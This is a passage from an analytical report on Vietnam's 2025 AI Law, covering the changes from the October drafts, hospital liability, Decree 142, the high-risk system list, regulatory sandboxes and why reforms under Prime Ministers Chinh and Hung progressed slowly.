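Every version of the law kept the principle of human control. In the English text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* (2026), AI activities "do not replace human authority and responsibility", and people must keep control over all of a system's decisions and actions. This would be very hard to follow literally, because a bank's fraud filter may block thousands of payments in an hour and nobody can review each one. A more workable reading is that someone must be able to override or stop the system.

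The duties on the company and the hospital give the principle some force for high-risk systems. The final law also prohibits obstructing, disabling or distorting the human controls it requires, which neither October draft included in its list of banned acts. The principle has much less force for low-risk systems, because the law does not specifically require their makers to build in such controls.

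The rule for government offices became vaguer. The October draft barred state agencies from making fully automated decisions that directly affect people's rights, unless another law allowed it. Under the final law, AI may not replace an official's authority to decide, and the official is responsible for how they use its output. That still seems to rule out decisions made without an official, but it does little to stop officials from approving whatever the system recommends.

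Some rules became stricter between the October draft and the final law. The draft only encouraged providers of medium-risk systems to register, but the law requires them to notify the ministry. The draft also exempted systems for research and training, whereas the law exempts only defence, security and cryptographic work for the state. Losing that exemption may matter little to a university laboratory, since most duties begin when a system goes into use.

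The timetable tightened the most between the October draft and the final law. The draft gave existing high-risk systems 24 months to comply from the date its risk rules took effect. Because the high-risk duties would have started 18 months after the law took effect, some owners could have argued for a deadline as late as July 2029. The final law brings that deadline forward by about two years. During the transition, officials may suspend any existing system that could cause serious damage.

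The final law also brought back a form of localisation. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on "national AI infrastructure" if the prime minister puts them on a list. This infrastructure can include both private and state data centres, so the effect depends on which data centres qualify and how many applications are on the list.

The change to the compensation rules is harder to classify as looser or stricter. Under the October draft, both the X-ray company and the hospital would have been liable for harm, but either could have avoided liability by proving it had taken all required precautions. Under the final law, if everyone follows the rules and the system still injures a patient, the hospital must pay. It can recover the money from the company only if the two have agreed to that. The only exceptions are injuries that patients cause entirely and deliberately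 themselves, and those that result from force majeure or emergencies.

Patients at least know whom to claim against. But the organisation that uses AI now bears the risk, even when the fault lies in how someone else built it. A small hospital is unlikely to get good terms from a large supplier. That could slow adoption more than some of the duties the drafters removed.

### Fewer articles, but not fewer procedures

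Chinh complained mainly about overlapping laws and slow procedures, and several clauses in the October drafts were aimed at these problems. The 10 October draft would have let a firm file one impact report to satisfy the AI, data and personal-data laws. It required the Government to decide when an agency's silence would count as approval. It also gave the AI Law priority over other laws on the same subject, and set out how Vietnam would accept safety assessments from abroad.

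The final law drops the first three and only encourages cooperation on the fourth. The Government could restore some of this by decree, but the law does not require it to. For a firm worried about satisfying several ministries at once, these cuts may outweigh the benefit of a shorter statute.

The law is also short partly because 18 of its 35 articles leave details to the Government, including the risk criteria, the form of labels and the rules for sandboxes. This is the framework law that Chinh had asked ministries to write in December 2024. The Government can later change these details by amending a decree, without returning to the Assembly, but a company reading the law in December 2025 could not always tell which duties it would have.

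Ten of the 35 articles deal with computing power, data, money and skills. They set up a national AI fund that may accept risk and spend outside the annual budget cycle, offer small firms vouchers for computing and data, and put AI into the compulsory school curriculum. These are sensible uses of a law, but the need for subsidies suggests that legal barriers were not the only thing holding back infrastructure and skills.

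The support articles partly address VCCI's earlier worry that the first firm admitted to a sandbox could dominate its market. The AI Law provides for fair and transparent access to computing, data and test environments, with priority for small firms and start-ups. It does not require officials to admit competitors at the same time, so the first firm admitted still has an advantage.

### Chinh's part in the law

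On 24 September 2025 Chinh called for 19 draft laws and seven resolutions on technology. Ministries had limited time for each of the 26 texts, which probably explains some of the haste in the AI bill. Chinh also authorised the submission that Hung signed.

Chinh is not known to have commented on any particular clause of the bill, or of the June chapter before it. His documented role was to set the timetable and authorise the submission. The decisions to drop the rules on general-purpose models and to make hospitals pay for faults in systems they did not build cannot fairly be attributed to him personally.

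The changes did remove a planned role for the prime minister. Both October drafts would have created a National AI Committee, chaired by the prime minister, to coordinate the ministries' work on AI. The 10 October draft would also have had it resolve overlaps of authority between ministries. The final law has no such committee and makes the Ministry of Science and Technology the lead agency. The committee could have dealt with the poor coordination that had delayed earlier pilots, but it would also have added another layer of government.

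The prime minister still kept considerable power. He issues the lists of high-risk systems, of applications that must run on national infrastructure, and of priority datasets, as well as the national AI strategy and the training programme. Chinh held these powers for just over five weeks, from 1 March 2026 until he left office on 7 April.

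## What the reforms had achieved by late 2026

On 23 May 2025 Chinh told National Assembly deputies, "We are determined to remove institutional barriers to socio-economic development within this year," and called this a major commitment, according to VOV World. He was promising more than the Party had demanded three weeks earlier, when the Politburo's Resolution 66 asked the state to clear most legal bottlenecks in 2025.

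### The count in January 2026

On 17 January 2026 Chinh's law-review committee presented its results. VNA's *Law-making for development is fundamental, strategic, long-term* reports that the Government and ministries had handled 3,093 issues and recommendations about legal rules since 2020. They had settled 2,142 and were still reviewing 817. Another 92 turned out not to be legal bottlenecks, and 44 went to other authorities. These parts add up to 3,095, a negligible two more than the total. A copy of the report published under the same title in Đại biểu Nhân dân (2026) has the same figures.

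More than a quarter of the issues were still open after the deadline, so Chinh had not fully kept his promise. On 27 February the Government nevertheless said that it had largely dealt with the major legal bottlenecks in 2025, which was the Party's softer target, according to VOV's *PM pushes for legal overhaul to drive double-digit growth* (2026). The Government may have met that target if most of the 817 open issues were minor, but the count doesn't separate major issues from minor ones.

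The meaning of "settled" is also unclear. In September 2025 officials said that 1,237 recommendations did not concern legal bottlenecks, but the January count put only 92 in that category. The two counts may cover different complaints, but the most likely explanation is that agencies counted a complaint as settled once they had answered it. In that case, many of the 2,142 involved no change to any law. The count also begins in 2020, before Chinh took office, so it doesn't show how much the Government cleared in 2025.

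The other figures measure the volume of work. In 2025 the Government submitted 99 laws and resolutions to the Assembly and issued 374 decrees. A decree that creates a licence counts the same as one that abolishes a licence. Passing the AI chapter in June and replacing it in December took two laws but left firms with one set of AI rules. Measuring the effect would require comparing how long permits took, or how many new products reached customers, before and after a change. *Vietnam's Digital Transformation* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) comes closer by studying Vietnam's exports of services that firms can deliver online, but its data end in 2024, before the new laws.

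At the January meeting, Chinh also ranked the purposes of law-making, putting development ahead of prevention and control. He called law-making for development "fundamental, strategic, and long-term" and law-making for prevention and control "regular and important". The Digital Technology Industry Law had already followed that order, since its incentives started six months before its AI rules. Chinh also complained that guiding documents were late, and told ministers to avoid a situation where "laws await decrees and decrees await circulars".

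### The AI Law waits for its details

Six weeks later the AI Law took effect without its main decree. The Ministry of Science and Technology had opened a consultation on the details on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The Government issued Decree 142/2026 on 30 April, and it took effect the next day, two months after the law. Chinh had left office by then, so the Government of his successor, Le Minh Hung, finished the decree that Chinh's had begun.

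The decree made compliance easier in some ways. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a company that has already assessed how its system affects personal data can use that assessment in its AI risk file or in place of the file. This restores part of the single-report idea that the drafters had cut from the October 2025 bill. The decree also keeps many internal office tools and creative uses, such as games and films, out of the higher risk classes.

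Owners of existing AI systems had to file a notice and a transition plan through the online portal before 30 June, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. But Tilleke & Gibbins noted that, as of 5 June, the ministry had not launched the portal or announced a formal alternative.

The list of high-risk systems took longer still. LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows that Ho Quoc Dung, a deputy prime minister, signed it on 30 June. It took effect on 15 August, five and a half months after the law. MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts 46 systems:

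| Field | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 31 | Highly autonomous driving, traffic signals, control of critical infrastructure |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | Ranking applications for state support, suspending benefits on suspicion of fraud |
| Education | 3 | Automatic marking and ranking of pupils, monitoring their behaviour |
| Healthcare | 2 | Surgical assistance and robots |
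| Banking | 2 | Automatic transactions and credit decisions |
| Courts | 1 | Large-scale biometric identification in public-interest civil cases |

Only systems on the list have to meet the high-risk duties, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). This makes the law much narrower in practice than its text suggests. The duties would probably not apply to the company in the earlier example, which sells hospitals a system for reading X-rays. The health entries cover surgical systems and what Thuy Dung's *Gov't promulgates list of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026) describes as machines that AI controls automatically. They do not appear to cover software that only interprets images. If they don't, a patient harmed by a missed tumour would also lose the law's automatic claim against the hospital. This is a surprising gap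 in a law meant to protect life and health, though the prime minister could close it by extending the list.

Many entries on the high-risk list apply only when nobody meaningfully reviews the system's output before it becomes a decision. A bank could therefore keep a lending model off the list by having an employee check each recommendation. This is a good incentive if the employee has the time and authority to disagree. If not, the employee only signs off on the model's recommendations, and the bank still avoids the high-risk duties. Regulators will have to decide which reviews count as meaningful.

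Listed systems launched in the six months after the list took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, the same deadline as most existing systems. It is too early to judge whether the high-risk rules prevent harm or discourage investment.

Decree 142 also created a voluntary sandbox for AI. As Viet An Law describes it, a firm applies online with a test plan and must show that its system is innovative, uses new technology or works in a new way. If the test directly threatens lives or could damage property on a large scale, the firm needs liability insurance or an equivalent guarantee. The decree sorts tests into three tiers. In the first two tiers, a province approves tests that stay within its borders, and a ministry approves tests that cross provincial borders. The Ministry of Public Security approves every test in the third tier.

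The approval certificate sets the place, length and size of the test, and states which legal duties the firm may skip or meet in reduced form. In Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026), Tran Anh Tu, an official at the Ministry of Science and Technology, stresses that the certificate gives the firm no automatic right to deploy the system after the test.

Viet An Law warns that an AI start-up may come under both this decree and Decree 353, which has governed a general sandbox for digital technology since January 2026. One product could therefore face two sets of sandbox rules, even though the campaign opposed overlapping laws.

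### The first trials

No system is publicly known to have entered the AI sandbox under Decree 142. But at least three technology trials had official approval under other rules by September 2026:

- **Drones in Dien Bien.** This mountainous north-western province is testing them with the postal company VNPost and the technology firm FPT. VietQ's *Điện Biên tiên phong thử nghiệm sandbox cho kinh tế không gian* (2026) reports that the scheme waives or relaxes two minimum conditions for flying and cuts about 60 testing and assessment requirements.
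- **Self-driving vehicles at Hoa Lac High-Tech Park, Hanoi.** Phenikaa-X, a Vietnamese company, has 24 months to test buses, robotaxis and other robotic vehicles, according to Viet Nam News' *Hà Nội launches regulatory sandbox for autonomous vehicles, rare earth technology* (2026).
- **Rare earths at the same park.** A mining technology company is testing a way to produce mixed rare earth oxides on a semi-industrial scale.

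The drone trial is the best evidence for Chinh's claim. Nguyen Van Thuat, a ministry official, said the biggest challenge for this new industry was restrictive regulation, not engineering. The 60 requirements include rules on radio frequencies, electromagnetic compatibility and proof of past operations. Chinh had not identified specific obstacles of this kind when he spoke to the AI industry in March 2025.

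Removing them still took a lot of administrative work. The ministry and the province were still finishing the paperwork in early May, seven months after the STI Law took effect, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam accelerates sci-tech sandbox* (2026). Later in May, a deputy minister, Bui Hoang Phuong, said that the Ministry of National Defence had approved flights in selected areas and granted exemptions (Bạch Dương, *Vietnam establishes legal framework for technology sandbox mechanism*, 2026). By the end of July, nearly ten other localities wanted to do something similar.

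Hanoi moved faster. Its sandbox is based on a new Capital Law and on rules the city council adopted on 2 June, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Hà Nội* (2026). The city presented the two approvals 100 days later, which suggests that clear local rules can produce quick decisions. But Phenikaa-X had already developed a self-driving system under the old rules, through more than five years of research and tens of thousands of kilometres of trials. The sandbox mainly gives it a way to gather the evidence officials need before they allow commercial use.

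Ho Chi Minh City was still drafting its own rules in November. The draft would give firms temporary access to state data, laboratories and other public assets, according to VnExpress' *Doanh nghiệp TP HCM có thể được tiếp cận nguồn lực công* (2026). Dân trí's *TPHCM xem xét các điều kiện được áp dụng thử nghiệm* (2026) reports that the city was also working on risk controls and exemptions from liability for damage. The city could already license digital-technology trials under Decree 353, which had given provinces and cities that power since January. It may have wanted to offer firms more than the national rules did, or its officials may have wanted clearer protection for themselves.

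Not every promised trial had started. Vietnam Investment Review had reported that pilot digital asset exchanges would get licences by mid-January. At the end of August, investors were still waiting for a licensed exchange, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnamese investors await licensed digital asset exchange* (2026).

Officials now say that the law is largely in place. In May, Tran Anh Tu told Vietnam Investment Review that sandboxes were slow because each trial needs its own limits, monitoring and risk plan, and because many products involve several ministries, which must agree on which rules to waive and who will deal with an accident. He described improving the law as a long-term task rather than an immediate obstacle. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Triển khai Nghị quyết 57-NQ/TW* (2026), a government report from July, also describes the legal framework as basically complete and identifies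 implementation as the bottleneck.

The Ministry of Science and Technology prepared much of the framework, including 33 decrees since the start of 2025, so it has a reason to call it complete. Its officials do not entirely agree with one another, either. At the briefing where Thuat blamed restrictive regulation, Phuong said that even for drones the law was basically sufficient. Both could be right if the old restrictions remain in force but newer laws let officials waive them. In that case, the reforms have given officials the power to exempt firms, but firms still depend on officials choosing to use it.

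### Law-making after Chinh

Le Minh Hung kept Chinh's language and methods. Viet Nam News' *Institutional improvement key to driving innovation* (2026) reports that on 27 June 2026 he told ministers to clear "institutional bottlenecks and barriers" promptly. He credited To Lam, by then state president as well as Party chief, with the call for a new breakthrough in law. Like Chinh, he wanted less detail in statutes, and he warned ministries against writing tax incentives into them. He also announced a trial of performance indicators for ministries' legislative work. The indicators could improve the laws if they measure quality, but they will repeat the weakness of the January count if they mostly measure deadlines and volume.

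On 16 September Hung said that institutions must stay one step ahead of development. Viet Nam News' *Institutions must pave the way for development* (2026) lists the eight drafts his Government discussed that day. They included new versions of the laws on land, housing and real estate, all three of which Nguyen Dinh Cung said in 2024 had failed to free the property market. The investment law was also up for amendment again.

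To Lam also asked for a 100-day plan to clear bottlenecks in digital transformation. A Party steering committee turned this into 50 tasks, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Clearing bottlenecks to digital transformation* (2026), published in August. The search for obstacles did not depend on Chinh, as one would expect of a policy that the Party leadership had adopted.

### Other reasons for slow progress

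Poor coordination is the best-supported rival explanation. Vietnam's government restructuring brought most digital policy agencies under the Ministry of Science and Technology, but the OECD finds that overlapping mandates and weak cooperation between ministries still hinder implementation. The drone trial fits this explanation, since it needed a province and at least three ministries. Local enforcement is a related problem. Technology firms told VietNamNet in 2025 that a gap remained between progressive central policies and what local officials did.

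These problems are "institutional" only in the broad sense of the word. Another statute will not make two ministries answer each other's letters.

An interview in Viet Nam News' *Tech ambitions hinge on institutional success* links slow progress on sandboxes to officials' fear of failure, financial loss and breaking spending rules, for which project managers often take the blame. Many officials may not trust the STI Law's protection until they see a colleague keep their job after approving a project that failed.

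Political interests are harder to test. In *Responsive Centralism*, a study published by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) argue that digital transformation changes who holds authority, who gets resources and what the state and society can see. These changes give agencies a possible motive for delay, because a shared database, for example, can expose an agency's work to others and weaken its control over information. The study attributes stalled programmes in some countries to institutional inertia and incoherent policy.

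No trial so far clearly shows a ministry blocking a technology to keep its own power, and having a motive to do so does not prove that a ministry did. The Ministry of National Defence had good reasons to examine the drone trial closely. Thuat himself warned of serious risks to security and flight safety if the state allowed drones everywhere too soon. It is difficult to tell from outside whether an agency is protecting the public or its own power.

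Shortages of skills and infrastructure also limit what legal reform can do. An expert quoted by VietNamNet said that retraining officials for digital work takes a lot of time and resources, and that some officials resist it because they fear losing their jobs. AI developers also need computing power, which is expensive. In October 2026 Hoang Anh Tu, another official at the Ministry of Science and Technology, called the legal framework for strategic technologies largely complete, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam builds regulatory framework to accelerate strategic technology development* (2026). The ministry had proposed shared laboratories to the prime minister, where start-ups could use computing power for AI, but these were still only a proposal.
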